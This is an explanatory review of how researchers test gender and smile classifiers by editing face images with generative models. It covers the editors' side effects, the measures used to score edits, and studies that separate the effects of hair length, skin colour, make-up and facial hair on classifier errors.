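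### Diffusion editors and the exaggerated smile

A diffusion model can edit a photograph of a person by running its noise-removing steps backwards, using the photograph's original labels, until the photograph becomes a noise pattern. It then removes the noise from that pattern with one label changed. The pattern serves as the latent code and preserves the person's identity and the background.

The new label often has too little effect, so most editors add classifier-free guidance. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the labels and once without them, and the editor uses

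prediction without labels + *ω* × (prediction with labels − prediction without labels).

With *ω* = 1, this is the prediction with labels. A larger *ω* exaggerates the labels' effect. But the list describes the whole face, so guidance also exaggerates the effect of labels that the user did not change.

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* tests an editor trained on celebrity photographs labelled for gender, smiling and youth. Strengthening the guidance to make a face more feminine also exaggerated its smile. The experimenters measured this effect by editing 1,000 faces and having a separate classifier predict each label. They then used one guidance strength for the edited attribute and another for the other attributes.

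| Guidance during an edit of gender | AUC for gender | AUC for smiling | AUC for youth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ω* = 1 | 0.918 | 0.866 | 0.798 |
| *ω* = 2 | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.850 |
| *ω* = 3 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.902 |
| 3 for gender, 1.2 for the rest | 0.997 | 0.874 | 0.759 |

The higher AUC for smiling means that smiling and unsmiling faces became easier to tell apart, although the edit was not meant to change expression. This would mislead an investigator testing whether a smile detector relies on gender. Editing a smiling man to look like a woman would raise the detector's score even if the detector did not depend on gender. If the edit also made unsmiling faces more neutral, the two effects could cancel in the average, so the sensitivity might look normal even though individual scores changed a lot.

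The guidance formula explains the exaggerated smile; the correlation between smiling and gender in these photographs was too weak to do so. Using a separate strength for each attribute largely removes this effect, but it does not remove side effects that the network has learned as part of an attribute. For example, make-up was not among the three labels, so if the network has learned to associate make-up with women, a higher strength for gender will add more make-up.

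### Editors that follow written instructions

The newest editors change a photograph according to a sentence such as "make the person's hair red". They learn from very large collections of pictures with text, so they can attempt almost any edit, and the investigator does not need to label attributes or find directions. But the investigator has little control over what else a phrase changes. In the training pictures, a "bob cut" is usually straight, and several editors straighten the hair when asked only for a bob.

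Some of these editors have separate guidance strengths for the text and the original image. Raising the text guidance makes the edit more visible, while raising the image guidance keeps the result closer to the original. Neither setting specifies which other attributes to preserve.

### When the generator and the classifier learn from the same photographs

Many investigators train the generator on the same photographs as the classifier because those are the ones they have. StylEx also uses the trained classifier's outputs to guide the generator's training. A generator trained on the classifier's photographs makes its worst editing mistakes where the classifier is most likely to have learned a shortcut.

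The gender classifiers from the beginning show why. In their training data, 95% of the women had long hair and 95% of the men had short hair. With equal numbers of men and women, 95% of the long-haired people are women, compared with 5% of the short-haired people. If an investigator computes a hair direction by subtracting the average code of short-haired faces from that of long-haired faces, the direction contains 95% − 5% = 90% of the average difference between women's and men's facial structure. Adding it to the code of an average man lengthens his hair and also moves his jaw and brow 90% of the way to those of an average woman. Classifier B, which uses only facial structure, changes its answer, and the investigator wrongly reports that the classifier relies on hair.

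If hair length and facial structure were unrelated in the data, subtracting average codes would give a direction for hair length alone, but training would also not have favored the shortcut. Fitting a linear classifier instead helps when the codes record hair length precisely. If they record it only roughly, the fitted boundary will also depend on facial structure, because it helps predict hair length.

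Monteiro and colleagues measured this kind of error with coloured handwritten digits. They trained editors to change the digit and keep the colour, then tested them on digits in random colours. When the training colours were also random, one editor's error in the colour was 1.3% of the colour scale, about the same as the measuring tool's own error. When each digit had its own narrow range of colours in training, the error rose to 10.7%.

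Resampling the training images to weaken the link between digit and colour reduced the error only to 6.4%, because many combinations of the two were missing. When 1% of the training images had random colours, the same resampling reduced the error to 2.3%. A few images of long-haired men in the training data may therefore help a lot, if they are labelled and the training gives them enough weight.

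An editor can also fail to produce unusual combinations of attributes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an editor trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. When the target was "male", the editor removed a woman's make-up but kept her long hair, since CelebA contains enough long-haired men. When an edit would have contradicted correlations in the data, such as adding a beard to a woman's face, the editor kept the original features. An older editor did add beards to women's faces, but the pictures looked artificial.

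Suppressing the edit makes the pictures more plausible but the test worse. An investigator needs unusual combinations of attributes because the shortcut and the correct rule lead to different outputs only in those cases. If the editor leaves the face unchanged, the classifier's output stays the same and the investigator misses the shortcut.

Training the generator on a different collection helps only if the correlations in that collection differ. In most collections of face photographs, for example, women wear more make-up than men. Balakrishnan and colleagues used a ready-made generator and still found unintended changes to beards and earrings.

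### Scoring an edit without a correct answer

An edited image has no true version to compare it with, so Monteiro and colleagues proposed three substitute measures. Composition is how closely an unedited reproduction matches the original. Effectiveness is whether an attribute classifier detects the intended change. Reversibility is the distance between the original and the image obtained by making an edit and then undoing it. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) writes reversibility as the distance between *x* and *F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a)*, where *F(x, a, a′)* is image *x* edited from attributes *a* to attributes *a′*.

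*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that always returns the original image gets perfect scores for both composition and reversibility. In the experiment with coloured digits, this editor's effectiveness was 10.5%, about chance for ten digits. An editor that ignored the original and drew a new digit with the requested attributes reached 97% effectiveness, but its images were about three times as far from the originals as a normal editor's.

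Real editors have to compromise between these extremes. Monteiro and colleagues tested an editor that represents each photograph of a celebrity's face with 42 groups of latent numbers. When it reused all 42 groups, the unedited reproduction was close to the original (a distance of 3.7), but edits of smiling often failed, with an F1 score of 0.85. F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect. When the editor reused only 8 groups, F1 rose to 0.93, but the distance rose to 20.9. An investigator who tunes an editor until every edit works may therefore be replacing more of the face.

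De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest checking whether making two edits one after the other gives the same result as making both at once. If adding glasses and then lengthening the hair gives a different face from making both edits at once, at least one of the edits affects more than its own attribute.

Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compared three types of editor on CelebA faces. A hierarchical variational autoencoder, which stores a picture at several levels of detail, did best overall. Its F1 scores were about 0.99 for smiling, 0.98 for glasses and 0.95 for gender, but only 0.65 for age, 0.61 for baldness and 0.44 for beards. The other two types, a simpler autoencoder and a generative adversarial network, did worse on those last three attributes. The simpler autoencoder also blurred the faces it reproduced, and the generative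 adversarial network altered facial features and the background.

These pictures were only 64 pixels wide, and the best editor failed at 256 pixels. The attribute labels had also had no effect on its output until Melistas and colleagues added a training stage in which attribute classifiers corrected that output. This kind of training can exaggerate other attributes, much as guidance does. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* reports that when a similar editor changed the apparent sex of the patient in a chest X-ray, the AUC for the other attributes rose by 0.09. It rose by 0.006 with a diffusion editor that used separate guidance strengths.

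### Which attributes current editors handle well

*A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (Nickabadi, Saeedi Fard and colleagues, 2022) singled out hair as difficult to edit because its shape and texture vary so much. Editors that follow written instructions have largely overcome this. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six of them on 1,066 celebrity photographs and produced about a million edited images. The instructions covered 169 specific changes to hair (including beards and moustaches), hats, glasses and gaze direction. Each editor applied four instructions in a row to the same face.

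Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that can read images, gave each edit two marks, one for following the instruction and one for leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The lower mark was the edit's score. The model also recorded eight attributes of the face before and after each edit, so that Nair and colleagues could count unrequested changes. The table gives the results for the five editors they tested on CelebA.

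| Editor | Score out of 100: hair / accessories / pose | Unrequested changes per 100 instructions: hair / accessories / pose |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 88 / 85 / 63 | 15 / 10 / 10 |
| Bagel-Edit | 80 / 88 / 60 | 18 / 8 / 14 |
| Qwen-Edit | 77 / 80 / 68 | 25 / 14 / 20 |
| Flux Kontext-Pro | 76 / 73 / 47 | 20 / 11 / 16 |
| Flux-Dev | 30 / 34 / 31 | 66 / 68 / 48 |

Nair and colleagues report an overall average of about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Flux-Dev, which its developers optimised for generating pictures rather than editing them, raises that average a lot. The other four editors average about 17 on CelebA. All five editors date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

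Edits to hats and glasses come closest to changing only the intended attribute. Hair edits usually succeed, but they often change other properties of the hair. Adding a bob cut also made the hair straight or brown, straightening hair turned it brown, and adding long sideburns also added a handlebar moustache. If a classifier responds to a bob, the investigator should test colour and texture separately before concluding that length is responsible. Changing the direction of the face remains unreliable.

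The editing tools also made faces less recognizable as the same person. Nair and colleagues used a face-recognition network to compare each edited face with other photographs of the same celebrity. For the four better tools, similarity on CelebA was 29% to 33% lower than before editing, averaged over four successive edits. Hair edits reduced it least. A classifier test normally needs only one edit per photograph, so the reduction should be smaller, but even a slight change to facial bone structure matters when testing a gender classifier.

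Unrequested changes were more frequent for some groups of people than for others. When Flux Kontext-Pro edited hair in CelebA, it made 25.5 unrequested changes per 100 instructions on men and 14.7 on women. In a second collection, which has labels for skin tone, Nano Banana's rate for hair edits was 32.1 for dark-skinned men, about twice the rate for the next-worst group. Part of the gap between men and women may come from the counting method, since two of the eight recorded attributes were beards and moustaches, and the second collection contains only 16 dark-skinned men. Still, an investigator who finds that a classifier is more sensitive to hair length for dark-skinned men has to rule out that the editor made more unrequested changes to their photographs.

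Nair and colleagues left out make-up, facial expressions, earrings and changes to the shape of the face, because the results are hard to judge or would affect identity. These are among the off-target changes that matter most for tests of gender and smile classifiers. The recorded rates therefore don't measure, for example, how often an edit that shortens the hair also adds lipstick.

### Errors in the measuring classifiers

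Most of these measurements depend on another classifier. To test how much that classifier's shortcuts matter, Monteiro and colleagues trained measuring classifiers on digits whose colour matched the digit, except for 1% in random colours. Accuracy at recognising the digit fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, and the error in measuring colour rose from 1.4% to 6.3%. Resampling the training data improved accuracy to 96.7% and reduced the colour error to 4.1%. The ranking of the editors hardly changed, so a biased measuring classifier may still identify the better of two editors even when it misestimates the off-target changes.

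The danger is greatest when all the models are trained on the same photographs. The editor may then add make-up when it lengthens hair, the hair detector may register the edit as successful, and the classifier under test may respond to the make-up. Together, these results would look consistent with the classifier using hair as a shortcut.

Even an accurate classifier can exaggerate small changes in attributes that have no sharp boundary. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on CelebA without labels and compared how often each attribute appeared in 10,000 generated faces and in real ones. The average difference was 0.71 percentage points for attributes that are clearly present or absent, and 3.25 points for attributes that lie on a spectrum.

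Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger figure to the classifier that labelled the faces. Suppose a generator raises every face's score for each attribute by the same small amount. If 30 of 1,000 faces lie just below the threshold for pale skin and only 2 just below the one for glasses, the measured share rises by 3 percentage points for pale skin and 0.2 for glasses. For the same reason, a count of off-target changes can make an editor look worse on skin tone than on glasses even when it shifts both scores by the same small amount. Comparing the classifier's scores before and after an edit, rather than its yes-or-no labels, avoids this problem.

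These generators may still be biased despite the close match in frequencies. A generator that faithfully reproduces its training data also reproduces how often each attribute occurs there, and probably which attributes occur together.

Language models that judge images have similar limits. When Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded the attributes of images, it agreed with human annotators 79.65% of the time. If it makes the same error before and after an edit, the result is unaffected because the recorded attribute stays the same, but an error in only one of the two images counts as an unrequested change. The true rate of unrequested changes is perhaps 10% to 20%, so such errors could make up a noticeable part of the measured total. The judge is also closely related to Nano Banana, the image-editing version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best average score on CelebA. The face-recognition network,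 which is independent of both, also placed Nano Banana among the best at preserving identity.

People can check the edits instead. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes two sets of face pairs made with an instruction-following editor. Five annotators compared the original and edited pictures and rejected pairs in which the intended attribute had not changed or another attribute, such as make-up, had. This catches changes that automatic detectors miss, but it also affects which faces remain in the test. If an editor makes more unrequested changes to dark-skinned men, the annotators will reject more photographs of them, and the finished test will provide less evidence about how the classifier treats that group.

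## Experiments that edit attributes chosen in advance

*Is that a boy or a girl?* (Kerry Rodden, 2017) tested what a gender classifier relies on using ordinary photographs, before generators could convincingly change a single attribute of a face. According to Denton and colleagues, Rodden ran the classifier on pictures of the same person with different hair lengths, facial expressions and other characteristics, and looked at how the output changed. Real photographs contain no traces of a generator, and they show combinations of attributes that actually occur. But two pictures of one person with long and short hair usually differ in lighting, angle and clothing too, and researchers have to find or take a picture for every combination they want to test.

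Covering part of a photograph is easier than editing an attribute in it. For Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019), researchers built a gender classifier and ran it on photographs with different parts of people's faces covered. In *How Does a Computer “See” Gender?*, Baronavski and Bell (2020) present an interactive version and conclude that it is hard to find consistent patterns in which features are decisive. Covering a mouth also doesn't show whether its shape or its lipstick mattered, and a face with a patch over it is unlike the faces in most training photographs.

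### Changing skin colour and cropping out hair

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, edited real photographs by applying arithmetic to their colours. They wanted to explain why commercial gender classifiers had been much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for anybody else in earlier tests on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of parliamentarians' portraits. They assembled a close copy of the benchmark, with 1,204 portraits, and ran the commercial classifier of IBM, where most of them worked. It correctly classified 82.5% of dark-skinned women, 98.5% of light-skinned women and over 99% of men.

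To change skin colour, they described each pixel by one brightness value and two colour values. Skin in the portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, so they could lighten or darken a face by changing the brightness of its skin pixels. One method shifted the brightness of every skin pixel by the same amount. The other remapped the brightness values so that their distribution matched that of lighter or darker skin. This was slower, but the results looked more realistic.

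Lightening the skin in images of dark-skinned women changed the classifier's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of the women with the first method and 76.6% with the second. The average change was indistinguishable from zero with the first method. With the second, the score shifted towards "woman" by an average of between 0.003 and 0.071 (95% confidence interval). Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin colour by itself has a minimal effect.

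That is a fair description of the average woman in the set, but it is less accurate for the women the classifier got wrong. The classifier misclassified about 35 of the 212 dark-skinned women. Lightening their skin corrected 5 of these errors with the first method and 9 with the second, or about a seventh and a quarter of them. The net improvement may be smaller, because these counts leave out any women for whom lightening turned a right answer into a wrong one.

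Muthukumar and colleagues had noticed that most of the misclassified women had short hair, so they labelled every woman's hair as short or long.

| Women in the portraits | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy with long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Short hair was more common among the dark-skinned women, so it could explain part of the disparity, and the table allows a rough estimate of how much. With these shares, the overall accuracies are about 80% for dark-skinned women and 95% for light-skinned women, slightly below the totals that Muthukumar and colleagues report. If only 46% of the dark-skinned women had had short hair, their accuracy would have been about 84%, so the difference in hair length accounts for about 4 of the 15 points, and most of the gap remains between women with the same hair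 length.

These comparisons are between different women, so the obvious next step was to edit each woman's hair. Muthukumar and colleagues considered this too difficult because the generators of the time did not change one attribute without changing others, and were trained on celebrity photos. Instead, they cropped the portraits so that no hair was visible. IBM's service could not be restricted to such small crops, so they trained new classifiers on cropped faces. One was right for 66% of dark-skinned women and 81% of light-skinned women. Another, which used features from a newer network, was right for 75% to 82% of dark-skinned women and 95% to 98% of light-skinned women, depending on its settings.

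This result shows that a classifier can be less accurate for dark-skinned women without any information about hair, so hair is not necessary for the disparity. They take it as a sign that hair is unimportant, but IBM's classifier may still rely on hair. A classifier trained on hairless pictures has to use the face, so its behaviour is weak evidence about what a classifier uses when it can see both the face and hair.

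In their last experiment, Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the smallest part of each picture that was enough, on its own, to produce the same answer from a network trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. This was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, with the lips red or pink, and the nose and forehead for men. They suspected that the network was relying on make-up, which celebrities wear a lot of in photographs, but they did not test this by adding or removing it.

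### Lipstick, goatees and a smile detector

A year later, Denton and colleagues made such edits to test a classifier that detects smiling. They trained it on CelebA, and it classified 89% of test photographs correctly. They chose a smile detector because its uses are mostly harmless, and they declined to edit gender itself.

Denton and colleagues derived their attribute directions from CelebA's labels. Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in that dataset, so a direction for lipstick could also have added some of a smile, and a change in the classifier's output would have been correct. To prevent this, they chose the photographs for each direction so that smiling was equally common among faces with and without the attribute. They also balanced the gender label, to separate lipstick from the other features that distinguish women from men in CelebA.

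The test used pairs of faces generated from random latent codes. The first face came from the original code, and the second from the same code moved a full step along one direction. The generator produced both pictures, so re-generation cannot explain a difference between them. The flip rates for each direction were as follows.

| Edit | "Not smiling" answers that became "smiling" | "Smiling" answers that became "not smiling" |
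|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy make-up | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Stubble | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Younger | 2.6% | 7.0% |

The main evidence is the imbalance between the two columns. When adding lipstick flipped the classifier's answer, the new answer was almost always "smiling", and when adding a goatee flipped it, the new answer was almost always "not smiling". If the classifier were merely unstable, so that any disturbance could change an uncertain answer, each edit should cause flips in both directions. Removing beards had the opposite effect to adding a goatee, at about the same strength. The classifier's score also rose or fell in proportion to the size of the step, which suggests that it responds steadily to the attribute rather than failing suddenly at some degree of distortion.

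Denton and colleagues also give the classifier's error rates on real photographs, and most of them fit the results of the edits. The classifier missed 4.2% of the smiles of people wearing lipstick and 11.3% of the smiles of people without it. It wrongly reported a smile for 17.5% of unsmiling people with lipstick and 12.1% of those without. It missed more smiles among people with goatees than among people without them (13.0% against 6.7%) and reported fewer false ones (10.5% against 14.7%). One would expect both results if lipstick pushed the classifier towards answering "smiling" and a goatee pushed it away.

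The result for age does not match the classifier's errors on real photographs. In the edited images, the classifier was less likely to label young faces as smiling, so it should miss more smiles among young people, but on real photographs it missed 6.5% of their smiles, compared with 8.2% for older people. The age edit also had the weakest effect in the table, and it probably changes more things at once than the other five edits.

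The real photographs alone could not show whether the classifier was responding to lipstick or to gender, because lipstick-wearers are mostly women and the classifier missed 5.0% of women's smiles but 11.2% of men's. The edits separate lipstick from gender only as far as the balancing worked, and the balancing depended on whatever photographs CelebA contains of men with lipstick or women with goatees. The edits to heavy make-up, lipstick, stubble and beards might all have changed how masculine or feminine a face looked, and the table would look much the same if the classifier were responding to that.

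Denton and colleagues discarded one striking result. Moving faces along the direction for high cheekbones changed the classifier's answers, but they saw that it also changed the mouth and expression. A smile raises the cheeks, so labellers probably see high cheekbones more often on smiling faces. Balancing the smile labels did not remove the problem, perhaps because the labels are only yes or no. Among faces labelled "not smiling", those with a trace of a smile could still have received the cheekbone label more often. The classifier's response to this edit therefore doesn't show whether it relies on a shortcut.

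They judged by eye, on a sample of pictures, that the mouth stayed nearly the same when they edited heavy make-up, stubble, age or blond hair, and left a larger study with independent raters to future work. Adding heavy make-up also often changed the style or colour of the hair. The flip rates are therefore reliable evidence that the smile detector responded to something other than the smile, but weaker evidence that it responded to lipstick, make-up or a beard in particular.

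### A thousand matched grids of faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues accepted that edits would have side effects and had people measure them. They used StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, trained on photographs from the website Flickr. To find the attribute directions, they generated 5,000 faces and paid people to label them, because labels from a classifier might have built that classifier's shortcuts into the directions. They then removed the overlaps between directions. Before this correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

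They produced a grid of eight faces from each starting face, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 grids, or 8,000 faces. Every skin colour therefore occurs with every hair length, unlike in the parliamentarians' portraits.

Five people then rated each face on gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, make-up, smiling, hair length and how fake it looked. Balakrishnan and colleagues collected 520,000 ratings, including the labels for the first 5,000 faces. The ratings cost about $6,000, at 1.2 cents each, and took around ten hours. The raters agreed well, with a typical spread of about a tenth of the scale.

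The raters' judgments served as the correct gender labels. If the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, a classifier that answered "man" was correct. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this a measure of perceived gender, since a generated face does not belong to a real person whose gender could differ from what raters see.

They removed faces that looked fake and faces with middling ratings for gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713. Removing children and teenagers, to match the parliamentarians, left 5,335. These removals left some faces without all their matched versions. If the first round had removed faces at random, only about 7% of the grids would have kept all eight faces. The results therefore come mostly from comparing groups of similar faces rather than versions of the same face.

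The two classifiers tested were ResNet-50s, a standard type of image network. One was trained to classify gender on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, gender and age. Both made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Hair length made almost no difference for men. Changing skin colour had no consistent effect within any group of the same gender and hair length.

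### Correcting for side effects with ratings and regression

A comparison of error rates can mislead if the edit has changed something else. Suppose, as an invented example, that a gender classifier makes these errors on men:

| Invented error rates for men | Short hair | Longer hair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-shaven | 10% | 14% |
| Bearded | 2% | 6% |

Longer hair raises the error rate by 4 points in both rows. Now suppose that 20% of the short-haired men have beards, and that the edit that lengthens their hair also adds beards, so that 70% of the long-haired men have one. The average error rate is 8.4% before the edit (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) and 8.4% after it (0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6), so hair length seems to have no effect. An investigator who knows which men have beards can find the 4-point increase by comparing short and long hair separately for clean-shaven and bearded men.

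Regression extends this comparison to many attributes at once. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a formula that uses all of a face's rated attributes, each with its own coefficient, to predict whether the classifier will be wrong about that face. Because an answer is either right or wrong, the formula models the odds of an error. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise an error rate from 10% to 23%.

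Facial hair had the largest coefficients, followed by gender, hair length and make-up. Age also had a significant effect, especially old age. Light and dark skin had the smallest coefficients, close to zero.

Balakrishnan and colleagues list three conditions for reading such a coefficient as the effect of the attribute. The formula must suit the data, include every attribute that matters, and leave out any attribute that the tested one influences. They say an experimenter can never be sure of meeting these conditions.

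All three are doubtful in their experiment. The formula gives each attribute the same effect on everybody, which they know is untrue. This is a problem for hair length, because a classifier that treats long hair as a sign of a woman should make fewer errors on long-haired women and more on long-haired men. If long hair cut the error rate by 10 points for women and raised it by 10 points for men, a single coefficient would be near zero even if the classifier relied heavily on hair length. In this experiment, hair length made little difference for men, so the effects did not cancel out.

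Longer hair did not raise the error rate for men, probably for the same reason as in the invented table. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, and they name this as a likely reason the classifiers still got these men right. Long-haired men in the training photographs may tend to have beards, or the method may have introduced the link itself. The raters had recorded facial hair, so the regression could account for it, but the plain error rates for men with longer hair do not.

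Earrings are a worse problem, because nobody had rated them. Turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings, and Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that a gender classifier might use these to do unusually well on dark-skinned women. This is plausible for the classifier trained on CelebA, since Sarridis and colleagues note that earrings are strongly correlated with gender in that dataset. The added earrings also weaken the finding that skin colour has a negligible effect. If dark skin made the classifiers less accurate on women and the earrings made them more accurate, the two effects could have cancelled out. Once someone has noticed such a side effect, raters can label it and researchers can choose directions that avoid it, which Balakrishnan and colleagues count as an advantage of the method.

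The tested attribute influences perceived gender, because people judge gender partly by hair. If the raters and the classifier both label a face with short hair as a man and the same face with longer hair as a woman, the classifier has made no error on either picture, even if it used only the hair. Dropping faces of ambiguous gender removes some of these cases, but not those where the edit moves a face from one end of the gender scale to the other. The experiment measures where a classifier disagrees with people, so it probably understates how much the classifier relies on cues that people also use.

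### Why the parliamentarians' portraits gave a different answer

Balakrishnan and colleagues also ran their two classifiers on a copy of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Both did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial classifiers had. The two classifiers thus appeared biased by skin colour on the portraits but not on the generated faces.

Their explanation is that dark-skinned women in the portraits more often have short hair. A classifier that has trouble with short-haired women will therefore make more errors on dark-skinned women in the portraits, even if it ignores skin colour. The grids vary the two attributes independently, so its errors there depend on hair length rather than skin colour.

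Hair length explains some of the accuracy gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned women, but probably not all of it. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, while Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46% in their copy, so the two groups of researchers must have defined short hair differently. With Muthukumar and colleagues' labels, hair length accounts for less than a third of the gap for IBM's classifier, which was 15 points less accurate for dark-skinned women even when both groups of women had short hair. A finer measure of hair length might explain more. Any remaining gap must come from other differences between the two groups of portraits, such as facial structure, hair texture, make-up or the photography.

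The evidence is better on the narrower question of skin colour alone. Muthukumar and colleagues changed the brightness of skin in real portraits, and Balakrishnan and colleagues edited generated faces by shifting the generator's codes along one direction. Both studies found that changing skin colour mattered little on average, and their methods are different enough that they are unlikely to share side effects. In the portraits, skin colour therefore seems to have been mainly a marker for other attributes that the classifiers handled badly.

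The test results on the portraits suggest that a developer should add images of dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the results on the grids suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. To address the effect of age, the grid results also suggest adding more children and teenagers, and perhaps more old people.

But comparing real groups measures how often the classifier fails the people in each group, which the grids do not. People in real photographs also differ in hair, features and make-up, and the grids remove these differences on purpose. If the classifier gets dark-skinned women wrong more often than others because of their hair, the disparity is still real, whatever its cause. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that tests on real photographs give useful information about unequal error rates in the population tested, but they object to using them to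 find the cause or to predict the rates in another population. An investigator who wants to know both whom a classifier fails and why needs both kinds of test.

### Editing one face at a time

In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) let a person make each edit instead of using automatic directions. StyleGAN2 feeds a set of numbers, called a style, into each of its layers, and different layers control different aspects of a face. The user picks a photograph, chooses other faces that differ from it in features such as make-up or hair, and mixes their styles into some of the layers. The program shows the resulting faces with the classifier's scores, and the user can reject any picture in which something else has changed.

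Kirchler and colleagues tried this on the gender classifier that comes with FairFace, using two photographs. In the first, adding make-up barely moved the score. Shortening the hair changed the prediction to "man" with moderate confidence, even when they also added make-up. Removing most of the facial hair changed the prediction to "woman". In the second photograph, lengthening the hair moved the score towards "woman". Adding make-up moved it towards "man", but the lighting also became brighter. They suggest that the classifier may rely mainly on hairstyle and facial hair.

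The result comes from only two photographs, but it agrees with the regression, in which facial hair and hair length came ahead of make-up. The two studies are not fully independent, because both used StyleGAN2 trained on the same dataset, and one of the two classifiers in the regression was also trained on FairFace. Still, their agreement suggests that balancing a dataset by race, gender and age, as FairFace does, does not remove the link between gender and hair.

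Kirchler and colleagues also tested a smile detector trained on CelebA photographs, which gives a partial check on the lipstick result. The effects varied between faces in ways that an average over many faces would hide. For one face, a moderate amount of make-up turned an uncertain answer into a confident "smiling" with no visible change of expression. Make-up had a weaker effect in the same direction on a second face and lowered the score on a third. Darker skin made "not smiling" more likely for some faces and had no effect on others.

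Their criticism of automatic directions applies to the earlier experiments. When they moved faces along a make-up direction derived from CelebA's labels, the shape of the face and the expression changed too. A person editing by hand would have rejected those pictures. Denton and colleagues used another generator and balanced their labels, so their lipstick edits may not have had the same fault, but the result is a reason to have independent raters check them.

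A person who edits images by hand usually has a theory about the classifier and sees the score immediately, so they may keep only the images that fit the theory. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that this confirmation bias can persist. A handful of chosen faces also does not yield a rate that other investigators could compare with their own. Editing by hand is better suited to finding hypotheses, or to checking by eye what a statistical result means, than to measuring how strongly a classifier relies on an attribute.

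### What the experiments agree on about hair

The experiments on gender classifiers seem to disagree about hair. Muthukumar and colleagues call it unimportant, while the other two studies name it among the main influences.

| Study | Classifier | How hair varied | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muthukumar and colleagues | IBM's commercial service | Different women with short or long hair | Accuracy with short hair 17 points lower for dark-skinned women and 9.5 points lower for light-skinned women |
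| Muthukumar and colleagues | New classifiers trained without hair | Hair cropped out | Still less accurate for dark-skinned women |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Networks trained on CelebA and FairFace | Short to medium, on generated faces | More errors on short-haired women, little change for men |
| Kirchler and colleagues | FairFace's own classifier | Edited by hand in two photographs | Hair length outweighed make-up |

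Most of the conflict arises because the experiments set out to explain different things. Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the cause of the disparity between dark-skinned and light-skinned women, and found that it persists without hair. The others looked for what changes a classifier's answers or causes its errors in general. A classifier can rely heavily on hair and also be less accurate on the faces of dark-skinned women. The figures for IBM's classifier are consistent with this, since its accuracy falls with short hair in both groups and is lower for dark-skinned women at either hair length. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also names hairstyle as one of the main reasons earlier work found gender classifiers less accurate for women.

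The experiments provide much less evidence about men. All the men in Muthukumar and colleagues' copy of the portraits had short hair, and many of the long-haired men in the grids had beards. This is a serious gap, because testing for a hair shortcut requires long-haired men as well as short-haired women. A classifier that labelled long-haired men as women would have gone undetected in the first study and might have gone undetected in the second.

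The size of the effect is also uncertain. Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened hair only from short to medium, and they measured disagreement with raters who may themselves have relied on hair length. Both choices would make the effect look smaller. The comparison of real women could make it look larger, because women with short hair may also wear less make-up or be older, and those differences may account for some of the 17 points. The evidence supports the conclusion that several gender classifiers of this period relied on hair length to some degree, at least when classifying women.

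### Tests of newer systems

These classifiers are all old. The IBM service was the August 2018 version, and the others were ResNets or smaller networks trained on CelebA or FairFace. Their particular shortcuts are weak evidence of what a classifier trained today on other photographs relies on. Researchers still use these experimental designs, with better generative models to edit the images.

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, from July 2026, includes a test that restricts hair edits to a marked area. The experimenters took 160 CelebA photographs, 40 from each combination of the target label and a sensitive attribute. They lengthened hair by hand-painting strokes of its colour where it should grow, and shortened it by painting over it in the background colour. A diffusion model then turned the strokes into realistic hair or background and left the rest of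 the picture unchanged. The experimenters then measured how often these edits flipped a classifier's prediction.

Restricting the edit to the strokes should prevent the beards that appeared in the earlier grids, since a stroke beside the neck doesn't cover the chin. Side effects can still occur inside the painted area. For example, shortening hair uncovers ears and neck that were hidden in the photograph, so the model has to generate them and may add earrings. Painting by hand also limits the number of photographs, just as rating every face made the earlier grids expensive.

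Instead of single-purpose classifiers, other recent tests study models that answer questions about pictures. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses an editor that follows written instructions to change the apparent race and gender of a face while keeping the scene, clothes and pose. This can put a woman's face on a body that looks like a man's, which is a new kind of side effect, and a model might react to the mismatch instead of the face. To check, the experimenters repeated the analysis using only pictures in which the edited face matched the apparent gender of the original body. The differences by gender remained, so the mismatch was not the main cause.

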